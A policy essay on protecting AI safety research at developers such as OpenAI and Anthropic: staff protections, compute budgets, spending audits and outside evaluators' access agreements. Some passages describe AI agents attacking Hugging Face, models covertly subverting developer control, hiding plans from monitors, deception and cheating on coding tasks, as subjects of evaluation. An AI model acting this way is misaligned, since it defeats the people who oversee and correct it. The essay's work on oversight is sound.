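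OpenAI was looking for a new head of its preparedness team at the start of 2026, according to Capacity's *Sam Altman creates OpenAI's 'head of preparedness' role to tackle AI risks* (2026). Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026) reports that Dylan Scandinaro began leading the team in February. The team seems to have had no permanent head for most of a year.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both accounts describe separate leaders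 for separate risks, and they disagree largely over whether a team still exists.

OpenAI had a plausible reason for the change. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Specialists who work beside the engineers may learn of problems sooner, but they may also lose the ability to compare risks across subjects, and they become more dependent on the managers around them. Candela described his own move as a return to hands-on work. Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI moved anyone because of an unwelcome finding.

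Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost a job in the 2026 change. A clause covering only dismissals would not have applied to that change or to the moves of Mądry and Candela.

| Way around the rules | Signs | Clause that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganising the team | The head has a new boss, often in product development, or loses many direct reports | The overseer must agree to any change in the head's reporting line, and to the transfer of more than a fifth of the team within six months |
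| Moving its work | Other teams run or sign the evaluations; the head learns of results late | Anyone who takes over a listed duty counts as holding a protected post, and the head must sign every risk assessment |
| Leaving the post vacant | An acting head stays for months; the company does not advertise the job | The agreed deputy takes over at once, and after 90 days the overseer may appoint a head from outside the company |
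| Dismissal by redundancy | The company abolishes the post, then advertises a similar one under another title | Abolishing the post needs the same consent as dismissing its holder |

The numbers in the clauses are suggestions, and a small team would need different ones. An overseer could spot most of these signs from a monthly staff list that shows each person's manager and duties.

Courts have already considered redundancy under a comparable rule. German law lets a company dismiss its data protection officer only for a serious reason. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its officer during a reorganisation that moved the work to an outside provider, and the lower courts held that a reorganisation was not a serious reason. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states may give this extra protection, as long as it does not keep an unqualified officer in the job.

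These clauses could burden companies that reorganise every few months. To limit the delay, the contract could treat two weeks of silence from the overseer as consent when a change leaves every protected post and its duties intact. Changes that remove a protected post or split its duties would still need an explicit answer.

None of the clauses can stop someone from resigning. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several departures from OpenAI in the summer of 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. People resign because they have a better offer, because they are tired, or because management has made their work impossible. The overseer should have the right to privately interview anyone who leaves a protected post, and the company should release that person from any confidentiality agreement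 that would prevent an honest answer.

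## Setting and protecting the budget for safety research

A head of safety research whom management cannot dismiss still depends on management for resources. The work needs money for salaries and contractors, staff with the right skills, and computing power ("compute"), meaning time on the specialised chips (GPUs) that train and run AI models. If an overseer protects only one of these, management may still be able to stall the work by withholding another.

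### Why computing power is often the limit

Computing power often limits how fast safety research at AI developers can proceed, and when it does, adding other resources does not speed up the work. For example, testing whether a training method removes a deceptive habit can mean training the same model with and without the method, then repeating the comparison under different settings. A team without enough computing power to run these experiments gains little from hiring more people.

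Extra money does not quickly get safety teams more GPUs. Developers order chips and data-centre space long in advance, so in the short run a GPU for one team has to come from another. Renting machines elsewhere is rarely an option, because a developer will not want an unreleased model to leave its own secured systems. Competition for GPUs is intense. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that increasing computing power is what drives progress in AI.

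Executives decide how to divide computing power among competing research projects. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models often had their requests denied or received too little to validate their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of OpenAI's computing power and investment. Neither side gave a figure for safety research.

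After a wave of resignations, a shortage of staff can limit safety research more than a shortage of computing power. Fortune (2024) listed eight researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, who had left OpenAI's work on the safety of future, more powerful systems, in addition to the two leaders of its best-known safety team. An overseer can find out which shortage matters more by asking each team leader what the team would do with 10% more people and with 10% more computing power.

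### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

OpenAI made the best-documented promise of resources for safety research on 5 July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work.

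OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. "Secured to date" fixed the base at July 2023, and may have included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The pledge set no yearly schedule. It also did not clearly promise the whole amount to any one team, since OpenAI called the new team its chief bet but expected many teams to contribute.

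Less than a year later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the Superalignment team had never received anything close to 20%. His half-dozen sources said that OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, that teams could request additional "flex" capacity between reviews, and that senior managers routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

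The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. One said it had existed from the start, while five others said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company. Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share. All the sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

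*Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a New Yorker investigation, later put the team's share at 1–2% of computing power. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This figure is harder to assess because the summary does not specify whether it is a share of OpenAI's computing power in July 2023 or of a later, larger total.

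Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike, thanking him and saying that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

That summer, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the 20% pledge. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not one team, and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. Counting all safety work towards the 20% made the promise much easier to keep. The 2023 announcement partly supports Kwon's reading, since it mentioned many teams, but it reserved the computing power for superintelligence alignment and described that work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make products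 such as ChatGPT safer.

The four-year period ends in July 2027, so on the most lenient reading OpenAI could still deliver most of the amount in the last year. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is doing so, because OpenAI never published a starting quantity or a record of use.

OpenAI's more recent commitments concern safeguards more than research budgets. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gave no amount. It did say it would move safety and alignment work first to its new, more secure computing environments, which gives that work some priority while other jobs wait.

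The same post contains another 20% figure, which is easy to confuse with the pledge. OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run trained models) that it monitors. If the monitored work used a tenth of a company's computing power, the monitoring would use 2% of the total. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring. This spending is a safety cost, but most of it pays for watching models rather than for research into making them safer.

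### Why the base matters

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power a year when it makes a pledge, and its total triples every year. A fixed 20 units a year is 20% of the total at first, 6.7% after one year and 2.2% after two. In general, if a fixed amount starts as a share *s* of the total, and the total grows *g*-fold each year, the share after *t* years is

*s* / *g*^*t*

The table applies this to the interpretations of OpenAI's pledge that one of Kahn's sources described. The last row shows a promise OpenAI did not make.

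| Promise | At the start | After one year | After two years | After three years | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Threefold annual growth in computing capacity is realistic. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's capacity had risen from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been about 2% of the 2025 capacity.

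A team can still have enough funding when its share shrinks. Some interpretability research uses small models and costs about the same every year. But a team that must study the newest models usually needs more computing power for each experiment as those models grow, so a fixed budget pays for fewer experiments.

### Ways to protect the budget

An overseer and a developer could write a ring-fenced budget into a contract or charter in at least five forms.

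| Instrument | What it protects | Does it grow with the developer? | How management could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | A minimum share of research spending | Yes | Relabel other work as safety, or move research outside the base |
| Fixed sum | A minimum amount | No | Wait while everything else grows |
| Endowment or block of shares | Income from outside the yearly budget | Depends on the investments | Refuse to provide computing power in exchange for the money |
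| Reserve released by the overseer | Capacity for unplanned needs | Yes, if the contract sets it as a share | Cut the ordinary budget by the same amount |
| Veto over cuts | What the teams already have | Only if a "cut" includes a fall in share | Keep the starting budget low |

#### A floor

The best-known proposal for a minimum level of safety spending comes from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty other researchers. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published in October 2023 and revised for *Science* in 2024, they called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted this spending to be comparable with investment in making AI more capable. The *Science* version cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety.

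A floor keeps pace with growth and is simple enough for the public to understand. If several developers accept the same one, none falls behind the others by complying. But the number is hard to justify, because nobody knows whether a third is too much or too little. A company that had to reach it within a year might also not find enough good researchers or worthwhile experiments. "Ethical use" is broad enough to include work that has little to do with catastrophic risks.

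The developer can also weaken a percentage requirement by shrinking the total it applies to. Suppose a contract reserves 20% of research computing power for safety teams, and the developer uses 100 units for research, so the safety teams must get 20. If management reclassifies 40 of those units as product development, the requirement falls to 12, although nothing has changed in practice. It is safer to base the requirement on total computing power and set a lower percentage, since a large part of that total serves customers.

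#### A fixed sum

A fixed sum suits salaries and multi-year projects because researchers know how much they will have, and the amount doesn't fall in a bad year as a percentage would. An auditor can also check it easily. A fixed sum is poorly suited to computing power because of the dilution described above. The contract could correct for this by giving the teams either last year's amount or a set share of this year's total, whichever is larger, but a developer in financial trouble might then be unable to cut safety spending along with everything else.

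#### An endowment or a block of shares

Caputo's idea of a fund that does not depend on the company's growth would free safety teams from competing for money each year. A $1 billion endowment that spent 4% a year would provide $40 million annually, and no executive could reduce it after an unwelcome finding.

A young company can give shares in itself more easily than cash, but shares do not meet Caputo's condition. Their value may fall when a safety finding delays a product, so the people they fund would still lose by reporting it. To meet the condition, the fund would have to sell the shares gradually and buy other investments.

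The OpenAI Foundation shows how large such a holding can become. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that OpenAI valued the non-profit's stake in the company at $130 billion in October 2025. In March 2026 the foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year, after an earlier pledge of $25 billion with no time frame. The $1 billion was for life sciences and health research, and for reducing some of AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. Neither the stake nor the pledges guarantee a budget for safety research inside OpenAI.

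An endowment also provides money, which may not buy the scarcest resource, computing time. The developer would have to agree to sell its safety teams a guaranteed minimum amount of time on its own machines at a set price.

#### A reserve released by the overseer

A developer could set aside, say, 3% of its research computing power each quarter and let the overseer decide on requests for it. The Superalignment team could then have taken its flex requests to someone other than the executives who kept refusing them. Other teams can use any capacity that nobody claims, so little is wasted. The overseer would also learn from the requests what the researchers are worried about.

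But the overseer would be choosing between projects, which takes expertise and could turn into the kind of micromanagement that reviewers criticised at the US Energy Department's laboratories. The overseer could instead check only that a request is for genuine safety research, and let the head of safety research rank the requests. Management might also cut the ordinary budget and tell the teams to apply to the reserve, so a reserve needs to be combined with a guaranteed minimum for the ordinary budget.

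#### A veto over cuts

If the overseer can veto cuts, it and management do not have to agree on the right level of spending. Management proposes a budget, and the overseer may block any reduction above a stated size. If they cannot agree, the previous quarter's allocation continues. This default favours the safety teams and lets the rest of the company keep working during the dispute.

A contract that makes the safety budget hard to cut may also make management hesitant to increase it. A team that needs extra GPUs for a three-month experiment might not get them. The contract could exempt increases that management labels as temporary in advance. It also has to define a cut as a fall in the team's share of computing power, because a constant allocation could become a tiny share as the developer's total grows.

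For a fast-growing developer, the most practical arrangement is probably a modest floor for safety research's computing power, a small reserve above it, and a veto over cuts in safety staff. Staff numbers grow more slowly than computing power, so growth dilutes safety's share of staff less, and researchers are harder to replace than GPU hours. Averaging the floor over four quarters would allow for experiments that need a lot of computing power at once.

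### What counts as safety research

Every measure that protects a share of spending for safety research gives management a reason to classify more work as safety research. Some of the disagreement over what counts will be honest, because the same work often serves both safety and sales. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, began largely as alignment research and then helped turn language models into popular products. Reducing a model's tendency to cheat on programming tasks makes it both safer and better at programming.

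In the following illustration, a developer uses 1,000 units of computing power for research and related work. Its reported safety share depends on how many of the rows it counts.

| Work | Units | Running total as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 40 | 4% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 30 | 7% |
| Monitoring the company's own AI agents | 60 | 13% |
| Training products to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 70 | 20% |

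A developer could truthfully report spending 4% or 20% on safety, depending on what it counts. The contract should therefore set separate minimums for research, testing and routine safeguards, so that growth in one cannot hide a cut in another. Otherwise, a large monitoring bill could use up money meant for alignment research.

For work that serves both safety and commercial purposes, the overseer could ask whether a product team would have paid for it anyway and, if so, not count it towards the floor. This strict test could discourage researchers from finding safety methods that are also commercially useful, which are the methods a developer is most likely to adopt. Counting half the cost of such projects would be a crude but workable compromise.

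Relabelled projects are easier to detect because the people and the code stay the same. The parties should classify all current projects before the floor takes effect. If management later reclassifies a project, it should also apply the new label to earlier years, so that the change cannot create an apparent increase in safety spending.

Reorganisations make spending on safety harder to separate from spending on other research. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). If the two groups also share a budget, the accounts no longer show a separate total for safety, and an overseer has to measure spending project by project.

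#### Research done by AI agents

Headcount is becoming a poor guide to how much research a team can do, because AI agents now do part of the work, and their cost is computing power instead of salaries. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports measurements of this shift at the company. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, these come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, though OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its prices.

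Suppose 10 of a developer's 100 researchers work on safety, and the other 90 each have agents doing 3.1 days of work per day while the safety researchers have none. The safety researchers are still 10% of the staff, but they account for only 2.6% of the combined human and agent working time. Agent time is not equal to human time, and OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. Even so, a promise about headcount alone would miss most of this difference.

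The computing budget should cover AI agents, and safety researchers should have at least the same allowance per person as their colleagues. But the overseer should not treat a rise in agent use as a rise in useful research. Agents can produce more experiments than people have time to check, and researchers may need to spend more on verifying the results than on generating them.

### How an overseer could check the spending

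An overseer can check most of a safety budget without judging the quality of the research. It needs records of who used the machines. The developer's own staff label these records, so the overseer should compare them with other evidence.

**Job logs.** A computing cluster's scheduling software normally records who submitted each job, how many chips it used, and for how long. The overseer can add up the chip-hours for each project and adjust for the type of chip, since an hour on an old GPU provides less computation than an hour on a new one. OpenAI already has part of such a record. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the company's Control Room, which gives research jobs unique IDs and can stop them from generating further model output. OpenAI built the system to stop jobs, not to account for compute, and it may miss work that does not run a model through the company's inference service.

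The same logs are also useful for security. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers have robust tools to detect AI agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. A developer that can trace every large job for this purpose can also report which jobs were for safety research.

**Queue times and refusals.** A team may have a large budget and still wait weeks for a free machine. The overseer should compare the median wait for safety jobs with that for other jobs of similar size, and count the requests that management reduced or refused. An overseer with a list of flex requests and decisions at OpenAI would have seen the Superalignment team's difficulties within a quarter or two. Queue times would also show whether safety work moves to the new secure environments first, as OpenAI says it does.

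**Headcount.** Payroll records show how many full-time researchers each team has, how senior they are and how many have left. The overseer should count someone who splits the week between safety and product work as a fraction of a researcher. It should list vacancies separately, because an unfilled post produces no research.

Two reviewers who do not work for the safety teams can each read descriptions of a sample of projects and decide independently whether they count as safety research. They should draw the sample in proportion to computing power, so that a large training run is more likely to appear than a small test. Suppose a developer reports a safety share of 20%, and the reviewers accept 70 of 100 sampled safety entries. The best estimate of the true share is then 14%. The margin of error is about nine percentage points around the 70%, which puts the true share between roughly 12%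 and 16%.

The reviewers will sometimes disagree, and the overseer should measure how often. Two people can agree by chance, so statisticians use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Suppose that in a separate sample of all the developer's projects, they agree on 85% and each labels 30% as safety. Chance agreement would be 58% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), and kappa would be about 0.64. That level of agreement is reasonable but leaves real doubt about some projects. A much lower value would mean the definition is too vague to enforce. A third person can settle the disputed cases, and the parties can add those decisions to the definition as examples.

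If each description takes half an hour to read, two reviewers would spend about 100 hours in all on 100 projects. Their fees should not come out of the safety budget they are checking. Even with more reviewing, a team that is short of its target near the end of a quarter could run unnecessary experiments to use up its allocation. Letting teams carry unused capacity forward for a year would reduce this temptation.

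OpenAI's current outside assessors may not examine the budget for safety research. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, lists model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems as the subjects of the assessments. Checking the budget would require different records, and probably people with experience in accounting as well as machine learning.

### What developers disclose

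Public figures on safety spending in 2025 and 2026 are scattered and measure different things. The largest recent promise involves Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, its first embedded evaluator. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages at least $200 million a year for each company. Without a breakdown, it is unclear how much is new money, or how much will go to Anthropic's own researchers rather than outside evaluation.

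OpenAI has disclosed a much smaller sum for research outside the company. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that this brought the fund to more than £27 million and that most projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI said it would have no influence over which projects the fund chose. The gift is of little use for estimating OpenAI's internal budget.

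The company has been more open about how it uses its GPUs, but it breaks the figures down by model, not by purpose. After it placed its Astra models under stricter security in August, the computing power allocated to them fell by 59.2% in a week. The Next Web reports that other classes of model took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The figures do not show whether any of it went to safety research. A contract could give safety teams first claim on GPUs that a safety restriction leaves idle, which would disrupt the developer less than taking GPUs from work already under way.

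Staff numbers are no clearer. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, and that fewer than 200 focus specifically on safety. These figures describe the whole field and are not a company disclosure, and the smaller number could change greatly depending on how safety work is defined.

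No standard filing gives the equivalent figures for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Alphabet and Meta report their total research and development spending to investors, but accounting rules do not require them to list AI safety separately. California's SB 53 does not require developers to publish a safety budget, and the EU's code of practice sets no minimum share for safety.

A legislature or an overseer could ask for a short annual statement of the share of computing power used for safety research, the number of full-time researchers, and the number of computing requests that management refused. Developers might object that competitors could infer their plans from these numbers, but percentages would conceal the size of the cluster, and publishing them six months late would conceal most short-term plans. The overseer would need the figures every quarter, so that management could correct a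 shortfall in time.

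## What monitors may see, ask and publish

An overseer can check a safety budget from job logs and payroll records. Outside monitors also have to test models, read internal documents and question staff to learn what the research found and whether the developer acted on it. Their contract with the developer, called an access agreement, sets how much of this they may do and what they may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators access in the autumn of 2026, on different terms.

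### What an access agreement has to settle

The agreement should start with the question the evaluators are there to answer. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, wants that question to come from the developer's own safety claims, such as a claim that the company's monitoring would catch an agent that tried to disable the monitoring. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove such a claim and publish the result. A precise claim makes it easier to work out which records and models the evaluators need. But the developer writes the claims, so evaluators who may look at nothing else could miss a danger that the developer has overlooked. The agreement should leave them some of their time, perhaps a quarter, for their own questions.

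The contract has to define which systems and records evaluators can open. A list is easy to enforce but goes out of date when a team adopts a new tool. A general standard, such as whatever an employee doing similar work could open, covers new tools automatically but is easier to dispute. Either way, evaluators need some assurance that the records are complete. Reuters reported that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they received a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. A developer could sign a statement listing everything it has withheld, so that an undisclosed omission would breach the contract.

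Unreleased models need their own clause, because a developer's staff may use a model well before the public does. In a January 2025 article, METR argued that models can be dangerous before deployment. Evaluators may want checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), versions without the usual safeguards, and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). They also need enough computing power to run their tests.

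Documents rarely record why a team dropped a test or softened a conclusion. The people involved can explain, but they may say little with a manager in the room. A strong interview clause would let evaluators approach any employee in private and forbid the company from asking what the employee told them.

Internal messages often contain the first sign of a problem, because engineers tend to mention something odd to a colleague before anyone files a report. They also contain private conversations and legal advice. One compromise would give evaluators access to the channels that research and safety teams use for their work, and let them request other channels by topic.

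On-site work reduces the risk of leaks. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week exercise in July and August 2026 in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI. Both had an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. However, an employee with doubts about a project is less likely to share them in front of an escort.

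Developers also worry about where evaluators work next. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion in October included a ban on working inside two developers at the same time. A cooling-off period would extend such a ban for some months after an assignment ends. This would protect developers' secrets, but few people can do this work, and a long ban would keep the most experienced evaluators idle or push them to take a job with the developer. A six-month ban for individuals, with no restriction on their organisation, would be less burdensome than a year for both.

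#### Publishing, arguing and leaving

The agreement must also list what the developer may remove from a report and how long it has to request removals. METR's assessment of four companies covered a period that ended on 16 March 2026, and METR's *Featured Research* dates the report 19 May, nine weeks later. METR and Redwood finished the OpenAI exercise on 11 August and published their summary on 22 October, ten weeks later. Writing and checking account for some of that time. Still, if developers had ten working days to request redactions and silence counted as consent, they could not delay a report by not answering.

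When the monitor and the developer disagree about publishing a passage, leaving it out until both agree rewards the developer for refusing, but publishing it by default puts real secrets at risk. The contract could instead keep the passage out for a short fixed period while a third party decides.

A developer should be able to end the contract early for reasons listed in it, such as a breach of security, but not because it dislikes a draft. After the contract ends, the evaluators should still have the right to publish what they had already found and, if the developer ended it, to say so.

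### The October dispute over editorial control

When Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to admit evaluators, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the private talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

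Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and would decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the evaluators learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, as it normally did, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

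The exercise that had ended in August did not follow what OpenAI described as its normal practice. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a full 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose any redactions, although they said they expected more openness in future.

An approval right lets a developer block a whole report, including its conclusions, by withholding approval. A redaction right lets it remove only certain kinds of information, so how much the two rights differ in practice depends on how the contract defines those kinds. Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" means everything the evaluator learned at the company, this amounts to an approval right.

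Even without an approval right, a developer can influence a report. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after comments from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from those edits and the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Investigators rarely admit this, and other evaluators probably feel the same pressure. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control of findings.

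### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, a week after the talks shifted, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a team from METR access like an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It wants evaluators to see this material and share their evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. It says evaluators should have expertise in testing frontier models and hold no equity in the company they assess.

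Reuters describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| One | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Two | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may challenge the redactions in public |
| Three | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier two |

METR is in tier three. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a UA.News article based on a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

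Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

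Reuters reports that three kinds of information are off limits to METR: customer data, legally privileged material (mainly confidential exchanges with lawyers) and model architecture (the design of the neural network). UA.News gives them as examples of what Anthropic may remove from a report. The difference matters because evaluators who have read a passage they cannot publish can still say whether it affects their conclusions, while those who have never seen it can only warn readers that it exists.

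A company could widen the exception for privileged material by having its lawyers run every incident review, which may let it claim privilege over much of the result. Tobacco companies used lawyers to help keep research hidden. American law protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts. An access agreement should repeat that rule, so that evaluators can see a log or test result even when the legal department has a copy.

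METR had already shown that it would publish an unfavourable judgement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its criticisms included the sample size, wording and framing of a survey that Anthropic relied on. Anthropic widened METR's access five months later, so in this case METR did not lose its role as an evaluator by criticising the company.

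Newer evaluators are in a less secure position. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in tier one. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights once the review is finished. This is a sensible way to test a new partner, but it gives SecureBio a reason to soften its criticism, because Anthropic will decide whether to promote it after reading the review. Published criteria for moving up a tier would reduce this problem.

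### OpenAI's November pilot

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's announcement, which offers access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible.

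| Assessor | Subject | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal computations show about problems during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | Terms not set out in the announcement's description of the work |
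| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests of models after their initial training | Terms not set out in the announcement's description of the work |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI has selected one such training run for METR to assess. METR would set its own priorities within that run and could sample checkpoints, recorded attempts and monitoring records. This would let it look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed, but only in that run. OpenAI and METR have agreed only provisionally on the second assessment, which would cover the monitoring.

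Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them at length. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims, in two stages:

- Training gave the models no incentive to subvert OpenAI's control.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
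- If a model did plan it, monitors could detect the reasoning.

This is close to the claim-based design that Apollo had recommended in September. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

#### Approved interviewees and attestation

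OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo may talk to. The assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

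Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was off for two days during training. Apollo can report this if it asks for the tool's logs and finds the gap. If the logs no longer exist, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI may refuse, in which case readers learn that Apollo wanted to report something and could not.

The rule is reasonable because people misremember, repeat rumours and describe projects they know only second-hand, and a published error could damage both the company and the evaluator. But when Apollo requests attestation, OpenAI learns that somebody has talked. With a short list of approved interviewees, managers might easily guess who. Apollo could lower this risk by combining statements from several people in one request, or by looking for documents first and requesting attestation only as a last resort.

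### Whether the pilot keeps Altman's promise

In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that their access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because staff can point out what an outsider has failed to consider. She also objected that none of the groups can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and could not read internal messages would have trouble doing an ordinary job.

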